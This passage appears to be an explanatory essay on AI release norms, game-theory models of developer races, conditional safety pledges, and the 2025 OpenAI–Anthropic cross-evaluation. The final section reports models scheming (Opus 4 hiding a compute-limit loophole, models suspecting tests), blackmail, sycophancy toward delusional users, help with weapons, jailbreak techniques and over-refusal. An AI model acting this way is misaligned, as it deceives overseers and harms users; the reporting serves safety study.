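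Critics therefore called the decision purely symbolic, and Leahy largely agreed. He wrote that learning of the failure had, if anything, encouraged him to publish, since most of the danger had gone. He still held back for two reasons. Someone might save computing power by training a stronger model from his, though he had not tested this. He also thought publishing would undermine his message that researchers should cooperate by default before someone succeeds in building a dangerous model.

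The objection does not defeat Shlegeris's argument, because a symbolic act can still help to set a precedent, but it does make Leahy's case weaker evidence that the argument works. The model Leahy withheld was bad, and nobody knows whether he would have stuck to his decision if it had been good. Even a perfect copy published on 1 July would have come out only seven weeks before the Brown students' OpenGPT-2.

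Those students had the same kind of help from Google but released their copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that delaying a release works only if others find the model difficult to replicate. That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep GPT-2 from propagandists, but it does not answer Shlegeris, who had already conceded that publishing would do little harm and cared about the example it set.

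### Respect and status

Leahy may have changed his mind partly because people treated him well. He wrote that he tended to assume the worst and, when he first announced his copy, thought OpenAI might ignore him or turn on him. Instead, its staff took the time to teach him. Some readers suspected that he would have published out of spite if the same arguments had come with insults. They also noticed that, once his model had failed, refusing to release it on principle was the choice that made him look best.

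The OpenAI call is some evidence against this, because Leahy had an hour of friendly attention from a famous company and still planned to publish. But he admired MIRI and had distrusted OpenAI, so attention from Shlegeris may have meant more to him, and the earlier call may have made him more receptive. Two conversations with one person are not enough to tell whether the argument or the speaker changed his mind. He probably needed both the courtesy, which made him willing to listen, and the argument, which gave him a reason not to publish.

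Competing companies would find this hard to reproduce, because an executive who suspects a rival of stalling will probably discount even a sound argument for delay.

### Whether a private email would have been enough

Some commentators thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately and gone public only if he had no reply within a few days. His public deadline put pressure on OpenAI, and his post advertised how easily a student could attempt a copy. Zellers shared the post for that reason, arguing that it reflected badly on staged release. Giving attention to a public threat might also encourage more threats.

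However, private contact with OpenAI alone would probably have failed. Leahy still meant to publish after the company's staff made their case, and Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public post. A private email might also have gone unanswered, as the Brown students' email did.

Leahy could have given OpenAI a week's notice and then published his reasons. This would have been more considerate, and Shlegeris could still have found him. Much of the post's value was that it made backing down easy. Leahy allowed 25 days for discussion, asked for counterarguments and committed in advance to admitting it if he was wrong. Two companies discussing an unreleased model in private cannot invite strangers to argue with them, so they may never hear from someone like Shlegeris, who worked for neither side.

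### Warnings about models that prove harmless

If researchers show caution over many harmless models, people may stop believing them. That had begun to happen before Leahy's announcement. Howard reported the day after GPT-2's debut that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, and that some said the press should not cover the model because it was nothing special. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. The critic at Tech Trenches who saw Anthropic's 2026 warnings as a repeat of earlier ones traced the pattern to 2019. The early caution seems to have made a later warning less believable, at least to such critics.

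Clark came to see timing as a problem, since a person can be right about what will happen and still misjudge when. In an essay that Willison quotes, Clark recalled a saying among traders that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. In another passage, quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, he said it was better to advocate a few ideas that would be good in any future than to bet confidently on one future.

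By that standard Shlegeris had the better argument in 2019. Clark's warning about disinformation depended on what people would do with GPT-2, whereas Shlegeris had made no prediction about the model that could later prove wrong. A developer that says it is unsure and wants more time will likewise lose less credibility if nothing bad happens. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, but Leahy remembered the publicity as having made GPT-2 "something magical, something scary", and many other people heard it that way too. A modest request for time would have damaged OpenAI's credibility less, but it might also have attracted too little notice to set an example.

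### Protection for the company that is ahead

Leahy's original suspicion of OpenAI raises a different objection. If researchers defer even to concerns they think are mistaken, a leading company can ask them to wait whenever it wants to protect its lead. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. She also warns that closed publication systematically favours large institutions over small ones, though she thinks OpenAI reduced this effect by sharing GPT-2 with trusted partners.

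She answers that a company can withhold a model and still explain what the model can do and why it is being withheld. Outsiders can then weigh the explanation and publicly criticise a bad one, which helps define the norm. This is compatible with Shlegeris's argument, since AI21 Labs had publicly disagreed with OpenAI about the danger while following its timetable. However, outsiders often cannot check a company's reasons without access to the model.

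A time limit would provide further protection. Groups that deferred to OpenAI over GPT-2 had to wait at most nine months before OpenAI published everything. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which Shevlane counts as an attempt to limit the risks of AI research.

This time Leahy did not defer, and he co-founded EleutherAI. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3* reported that the group set out to build an open model that performed about as well as GPT-3. He later said that EleutherAI had never released anything that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it had delayed or withheld some discoveries because of their risks. His two decisions are consistent if the norm protects a developer that needs time to study a model but not one that intends to withhold it permanently. Such a norm would not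 help a company that thinks its model will remain dangerous.

Leahy has since become a prominent campaigner on AI risk. He led the safety company Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, according to the biographical article *Connor Leahy*.

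## When shared risk gives rivals a reason to trust each other

Connor Leahy lost almost nothing by keeping his copy of GPT-2 to himself, but a company that withholds a valuable model could lose a great deal, especially if its rivals do not wait. Shlegeris hoped that a norm of caution would give developers time to make dangerous models safe. In the same year, three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), asked when a self-interested company would keep to such a norm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes a game between two companies, each of which can be cautious or not. A cautious company tests its systems properly and is willing to delay or abandon one that may be unsafe. It can still compete with its rival in every other way.

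### The payoffs and the trust threshold

The game has four possible outcomes for each company. The letters stand for payoffs, or how good each outcome is for the company after counting profit, reputation and any harm it suffers.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is not cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | a | b |
| Company is not cautious | c | d |

The company does not know what its rival will do, but thinks there is a probability p that the rival will be cautious. This probability is what trust means in the model. A company can trust a rival it dislikes, as long as it thinks the rival has good reason to be careful. Caution is the better choice when

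pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The left side is the average payoff from being cautious, and the right side is the average payoff from not being cautious. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, the inequality gives a minimum level of trust:

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Here a − c is what the company gains by matching a cautious rival, and d − b is what it loses by being cautious alone. As d − b grows, the company needs more trust in its rival to choose caution.

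Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the inequality:

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A company explains how it makes release decisions |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | Joint safety research makes caution cheaper |
| Low advantage | c falls | Regulators fine a company that neglects safety |
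| Shared downside | d falls | Courts hold careless companies liable for harm |

(A footnote in the paper gives the opposite directions for b and c, apparently by mistake. The table follows the inequality.)

One change can affect several factors. For example, when two companies are almost level, each gains more by cutting corners while the other is careful, so c rises. Each also knows that its rival has the same incentive, so p falls.

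The analysis assumes that being first is an advantage. But late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge evidence that they often do better. If that holds for AI, c is lower and the problem is milder. The analysis also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues consider this a worst case and warn that treating companies this way may help make it true.

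### What a shared loss changes

Suppose a = 8, b = 1, c = 9 and d = 4, numbers chosen for illustration and not taken from the paper. If the rival is cautious, the company gets 9 by going ahead and 8 by waiting. If the rival is not cautious, the company gets 4 by going ahead and 1 by waiting. Going ahead is better in both cases, so no amount of trust would give the company a reason to wait. The rival reasons in the same way, so both get 4 when they could have had 8 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

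Now suppose that an incautious release could cause a disaster that hurts both companies. An expected loss of 4 might be a 10% chance of losing 40. The result depends on how the danger adds up:

| Case | a | b | c | d | When caution is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared loss | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | Never |
| Both lose 4 if anyone is incautious | 8 | −3 | 5 | 0 | When p is above 0.5 |
| Both lose 4 for each incautious company | 8 | −3 | 5 | −4 | At any p |

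If one incautious company is enough to cause the whole loss, the trust threshold is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5. This could happen if the first model released gives attackers everything they need, so that a second release adds little. A bigger shared loss lowers the threshold, so a loss of 10 gives a threshold of 0.25. The threshold never reaches zero, because a company that is sure its rival will go ahead cannot prevent the loss by waiting.

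If each incautious company adds its own danger, a company that goes ahead gains at most 3 but loses an extra 4, so it should be cautious whatever it expects its rival to do.

The loss from the rival's release doesn't affect the company's choice between releasing and waiting, because the company suffers that loss either way. A shared risk gives the company reason to want its rival to be careful, and perhaps to help the rival with safety. But the company will be careful itself only if it believes its own release would leave it worse off. So rivals facing the same danger have reason to trust each other only if each thinks the other believes this about its own release.

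The two companies may disagree about the size of the danger. Suppose the rival thinks the chance of losing 40 is 2.5%, and so expects to lose only 1. Going ahead while the other company waits is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 to the rival, the same as mutual caution. Going ahead when the other company does too is still better than waiting alone, so the rival will go ahead at any p below 1. A worried company that knows this should put p close to zero. If one release causes the whole loss, the worried company has no reason to wait either. Evidence might help where a promise of restraint would not, since the rival could become cautious if it learned that the danger was four times what it had thought.

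A larger prize can also reverse the effect of trust. Suppose c is 13 before the loss, because a company that releases alone captures most of the market, and each incautious company again adds a loss of 4. If the rival waits, going ahead is worth 9 and caution is worth 8. If the rival goes ahead, doing the same is worth −4 and caution is worth −3. Caution is now better only when p is below 0.5, so a company that trusts its rival more has less reason to hold back. Askell and colleagues note this exception, which they call an anti-coordination game. In this case, a developer that convincingly promises to wait could encourage its rival to release.

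Adding more companies makes trust harder. If a single incautious company can do all the harm, a company's decision depends on the chance that every rival is cautious. With three rivals, each 80% likely to be cautious and deciding independently, that chance is 51%, just above the 50% threshold for holding back. With a fourth rival it falls to 41%, and the company should go ahead.

### Trust in repeated dealings

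AI developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Askell and colleagues point out that when decisions repeat, a company's best choice depends mainly on how likely a rival is to match its caution or carelessness. If a rival reliably copies the company, the company is choosing between mutual caution, worth 8, and mutual carelessness, worth 4, so caution is the better choice even with no shared loss.

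Companies have to care enough about later rounds for this to work, though. Suppose one breach ends all cooperation. A company that breaks its word gets 9 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 8 each time. Keeping its word is better if each round counts for more than 20% as much as the one before. If the breach would bring in 13 instead of 9, the threshold rises to about 56%. A company that expects its next model to decide the race may not care much about later rounds. Askell and colleagues make the similar point that very fast progress could make the whole race more like a single decision.

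Companies can build trust by publishing their decision procedures, explaining why they released a model, letting outsiders visit and paying people to find flaws. Rivals are safer opening up gradually. If each reveals a little and waits for the other to do the same, neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step. A company that sees its rival take a risk by trusting it has reason to trust the rival in return, so trust can grow on both sides, though distrust can grow in the same way.

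Some forgiveness helps because companies make mistakes and misread each other. If two companies always answer carelessness with carelessness, one misunderstanding can start a series of retaliations that neither wanted. A company that sometimes lets a breach pass can stop this. But if it forgives too readily, a rival can cheat with little retaliation.

Rivals can't easily decide when to forgive a breach if nobody can say what counts as one. Suppose a company cuts its safety testing from six weeks to two and says that its new tests are faster. It may be right, or it may be cutting corners, perhaps without realising it. Rivals that retaliate may punish an honest company, but if they do nothing, its promise to test properly loses much of its value. Askell and colleagues concede that their simple division between cooperating and defecting leaves out such cases.

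### Models of a race

Game theorists had been modelling AI races for several years before the OpenAI paper. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. According to the forum entry *AI race*, the model fits any technology where speed costs safety and the first team takes a disproportionate share of the benefits. More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. According to the paper's abstract, the danger also increases as the teams know more about each other. One reason is that a leader who learns that a competitor is close behind will take more risks to stay ahead.

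This seems to contradict the advice to be transparent. But the teams in this model decide only once, so they cannot change course after learning about a rival.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea of shared risk to states. It argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race if the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing course alone. In one, both sides cooperate, and in the other, both race. The example above, in which one incautious company causes the whole loss, has the same structure. Both sides could still end up racing even when the shared danger is very large.

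A more pessimistic result follows from the payoffs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). One company deploys a powerful system first and another follows. The technology is worth V if it is safe, the follower gets a share S, and the leader pays a cost I. The chance π that the system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both companies suffer the damage D:

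- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage from a disaster, D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a company compares leading with following. If S = 0.2, π = 0.8, I = 6, D = 100 and V = 20, again only as an illustration, leading is worth −13.2 and following −16.8. A company that expects its rival to go ahead would therefore rather lead, even though it expects a loss from doing so. Making the disaster ten times worse would not change that preference. The damage gives the company a reason to wait only if it thinks its rival might wait too.

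*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* also warns that cooperation can make matters worse. A deal that makes both companies' projects more valuable may speed up deployment and so increase the expected damage, unless a fee discourages this. Rivals who help each other build better models are therefore not necessarily being careful. A related paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), acknowledges that its model is simplified because it has only two players, who learn about safety at the same rate. Real competitors are more numerous and do not invest equally in safety research.

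In other models, an accident harms only the company that causes it. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company can play safe and advance one step, at some cost, or play unsafe and advance one and a half steps. Each unsafe move raises that company's risk of a setback, but only the winner faces that risk, at the end of the game. The winner's setback doesn't hurt the loser, so the loser has no safety reason to care how the winner behaves. A real-world example would be a faulty product that ruins only its maker's reputation.

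The right model of the rivalry between developers depends on who a disaster would hurt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers face less danger from accidents with their own weapons. If so, developers have a selfish reason to be careful with their own models. However, Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than it could pay. A disaster that would cost society trillions of dollars may count for the company only as bankruptcy.

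### When two firms can keep to a safe pace

The calls of September 2026 for slower AI development led the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until one firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

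The firms are safe if both "pace", meaning that they advance at speed g. If the disaster rate is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety research, two cutoffs determine what they do:

| Disaster rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

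The lower cutoff is what each firm gains in profit growth if both race instead of pacing. When the risk is smaller than this gain, the firms prefer to race together. The upper cutoff is what a firm gains by racing against a rival that will race anyway. When the risk falls between the cutoffs, both firms would do better if both paced, but neither wants to pace if the other races.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, and is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. Under the paper's formulas, two firms that start level would each get 0.4 from permanent pacing and about 0.345 from racing. If a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that always races, it gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. A loss of only about 1.5% is therefore enough to make the firm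 race.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because firms then give up less growth by pacing. With g at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps when the risk increases during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers.

However, the leading firm has to give up its lead. In the paper's main pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader eventually slows or stops to let it. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because while waiting it would lose too much growth and be exposed to disaster. The firms may therefore fail to reach a safe pace if they start talking too late.

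Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Under this strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any departure. It works here when each firm can see exactly what the other has done and prefers pacing to racing. If real companies used it, a single misunderstanding could end all cooperation between them.

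Hidden models make pacing harder. If a rival discovers a firm's internal development only after a lag L, the firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) by racing in secret. With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. At intermediate risk, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough, but if the risk is high enough, they can do so with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag.

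Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, these firms can act on what they learn. A company has less reason to start a secret race if its rival will soon find out and respond. Information about a rival's progress can therefore either encourage a company to cut corners or discourage it from breaking its word. Rivals have more to gain from sharing this information if they have already agreed on what each will do when the other breaks its word.

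The paper does not estimate the disaster rate or profit effects for actual companies, so it cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic would race or pace. The two firms in the paper also agree about the danger, which real rivals may not. Because the paper counts disaster only as lost profit, firms may prefer to race at a level of risk the public would find unacceptable.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

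OpenAI and Anthropic have both published pledges that depend on what their competitors do:

| Company and year | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first | Stop competing and help it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a significant lead | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or has lost the lead |
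| Anthropic, 2026 | All competitors at the same level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

OpenAI made the 2018 promise in its charter, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a leading project believed the promise, it could take more time over safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it, so b would rise for that project in the payoff model. But the project must also be "value-aligned", and the charter leaves the specifics to be worked out case by case. It suggests that the promise might typically apply once a project has a better-than-even chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of human work, within two years. OpenAI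 and the project could easily estimate that chance differently. A rival would take a large risk by slowing down before the two had settled such questions.

OpenAI's 2025 clause covers the opposite case, in which a rival is careless. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust these requirements after a rival's unsafe release, on four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

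Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause reduces the disadvantage to OpenAI of being cautious alone, which could make it more willing to start out cautious. A rival could also infer that a careless release might bring a weaker response than continued restraint, or a stronger one, depending on whether the rival fears OpenAI's competition more than it values OpenAI's safeguards. The last condition limits how far standards could fall between two companies with the same clause, since each could relax only while it remained the safer of the two. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower their standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

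Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, recommendations for the whole industry, and the three pledges in the table. The two pledges that promise a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this level is reached when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the probable cause.

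Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, which in payoff terms means that d is greater than b. This argument is convincing if a careless rival would cause the whole disaster anyway, but less so if Anthropic's own model would add a separate danger. The policy describes one such danger, in which an AI system used widely inside its developer could sabotage the training or safety testing of its successors. A pause would reduce that risk at Anthropic even if every competitor carried on.

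Anthropic's new pledges to delay also don't apply when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The company promises to wait only if it is well ahead or if all its close competitors are careful. Even then, it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that all of them have good safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If every developer adopted the same rules, each could refuse to delay until the others proved they had good safeguards, so none would have to delay.

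The change may also have made Anthropic's promises less believable. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. A rival that shares either view will set p lower the next time Anthropic promises restraint.

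In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the three pledges do not apply. But a competitor deciding whether to wait cannot rely on this, because Anthropic could consider a pause and then decide against it.

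## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in 2025

A company that promises to wait only if its rivals are careful needs a way to find out how careful they are. OpenAI and Anthropic tried one in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. The tests concerned alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The companies wanted to know what harmful things a model would attempt if it had the chance, and did not try to estimate how often that chance would arise in ordinary use.

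### What each company could test

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. The two Claude models can do either.

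Each company tested the other's models through the public API, so neither handed over its model weights. Each relaxed some of its own API's safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. These filters are separate from the models, so relaxing them did not undo the models' safety training. The results therefore describe the models alone. ChatGPT and Anthropic's own products can add further instructions and filters, and may behave differently.

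The two companies did not have equal access to each other's models. Anthropic had to leave out any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with the API that Anthropic's testing tools best supported.

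Neither company's report states what the testers agreed not to do, such as keeping the tested models' answers or training their own models on them. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about either side's models. Neither report mentions a right for either company to edit or block the other's findings.

### The results

No model did best on everything, and the differences between one company's own models were often larger than those between the companies.

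| Test | Run by | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3, Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 with reasoning, o4-mini |
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | o3, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | o3 | Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |

When instructions conflict, a model is supposed to follow its developer first, then the business that builds a product on it, then the user. OpenAI tested this by hiding a password in a model's instructions and trying to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. On a harder set of prompts, Opus 4 once identified the trick in its reasoning and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but then printed it while explaining why the user's input was wrong.

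In longer conversations, users pressed the model to break a rule it had been given. Human testers had found these prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Claude's narrow lead over o3 is therefore weak evidence that it resists such pressure better, since nobody had searched for Claude's own weak points in the same way. Some of the responses counted as failures were also the right ones. For example, every model broke an instruction to speak only in verse and gave plain medical advice when a user described a friend's severe allergic reaction.

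A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a forbidden answer out of a model. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as encoding it or translating it into a rare language. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions put in the past tense. Both answered a question about which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective "in the past", listing examples such as segregation laws and propaganda. Many history teachers would give the same answer, so it is debatable whether this was a failure.

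Software graded the answers, often wrongly. In one case, a landlord wanted to discriminate, and the software marked Opus 4 down for explaining what fair-housing law required. After reading many of the answers marked as failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and the OpenAI reasoning models. They still found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly easier to jailbreak.

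OpenAI also told the models to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer. Far-fetched attacks, such as naming the model "Tutor of the Month", failed against every model. In the most successful attack, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, and all but one model gave away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better here than Opus 4 with reasoning.

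OpenAI tested how often the models hallucinate, which means stating something false as fact. It asked them about real people and gave them short factual questions, without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so Claude avoided errors mainly by answering fewer questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and got a quarter of the rest right.

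Which behaviour is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. The test also exaggerates the problem, because its designers chose short questions that were hard for ChatGPT. OpenAI says these questions are almost trivial for current models with web search.

To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, on 13 simulated jobs in which being honest put the model at a disadvantage. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a powerful tool, then faced a situation where using it would help a great deal. In another, it had to fix software that could not be fixed, and could falsely claim success. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and counted how often the model misbehaved or lied about it. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports average rates below 25%.

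In one scenario, Opus 4 used a loophole to get more than its fixed computing allowance. When questioned, it planned in its reasoning to give a technical explanation "without directly admitting to config manipulation". OpenAI's staff found o3's reasoning easier to monitor, because when o3 was going to lie, it usually wrote so plainly. They found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall, even though they had developed most of the scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Both Opus 4 and o3 sometimes noted in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test, so they might behave differently in a real job.

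In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user. It invented situations from 250 starting prompts and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. When their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple request. Opus 4 did many of the same things but usually needed a more elaborate pretext. o3 was more cautious, and wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

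Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be psychotic or manic. It typically suggested at first that the user seek help, then became encouraging after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3, which did best, once advised a supposed cancer patient on gathering evidence that an oncologist was poisoning them, and never questioned the patient's story, even when it grew to include multiple murders and organised crime.

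Anthropic also tested whether the models would resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to change the set-up for these two, so the figures are not comparable with those for other models. Bowman and colleagues treat the test as proof that models can behave this way, not as a measure of how often they do.

A developer is at a disadvantage when it tests a rival's unfamiliar model. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and in the largest test GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations. The disadvantage mattered most in a separate test, in which a monitor watched a model that had to do a harmless job while secretly completing a harmful one. Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's, which would make them look more dangerous, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap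 to software that discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

All six models have successors, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence about the companies' latest models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before the results came out. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 soon after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse. By September 2026 the companies were launching Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

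### What the companies risked

Each company let its closest competitor look for embarrassing behaviour in its models and publish the results. Anthropic's report describes GPT-4.1 steering a 68-year-old retired widow, who is worried about volatility, into cryptocurrency and other risky investments so that her adviser can collect higher fees. In OpenAI's report, Claude refuses to say anything about a sculptor whose biography o3 can write.

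Both companies could publish the results without much harm to themselves. When the reports appeared, OpenAI repeatedly answered criticism of GPT-4o by pointing to GPT-5. Publishing on the same day also protected each side, because a company that exaggerated the other's faults could expect the same treatment. The exchange resembles the gradual opening that Askell and colleagues recommended.

The companies also had to trust each other with what they learned. Thousands of conversations with a competitor's model reveal its strengths as well as its safety problems. OpenAI learned how Claude balances refusing to answer against making errors, which is useful for designing a rival product. Each company could also, in principle, have read the other's test prompts as they arrived and trained its models to pass those tests. This was less of a risk for Anthropic, which was already working to publish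 much of its test material.

It is less clear whether either company learned much from the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen the strength of its reasoning models in its own tests. It found the less conventional scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, valuable. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and ways to improve its tests. Still, learning that a rival already knew about its models' main faults is useful to a company deciding whether to trust that rival, because it suggests that the rival's internal testing is reasonably good.

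### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

After testing each other's models but before publishing the results, the two companies fell out over OpenAI's access to Claude. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in "direct violation of our terms of service". According to Notebookcheck, those terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering Claude or using it to "build a competing product or service".

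The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, called Anthropic's decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude*, she said it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. Her defence applies to the comparisons, but not necessarily to any use of Claude Code to help build GPT-5.

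Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it too described as standard in the industry. It did not say whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The distinction between safety testing and competitive study is hard to apply. If OpenAI learns how Claude answers a distressed user, it can use the answer to make GPT-5 safer, which also makes GPT-5 a stronger competitor. Anthropic can see from its records which questions OpenAI asked, but not what OpenAI's engineers did with the answers. A rule that allows safety testing and forbids competitive study therefore relies on the tester's honesty, unless the companies agree in advance which questions the tester will ask, which staff may see the answers and how long they may keep them.

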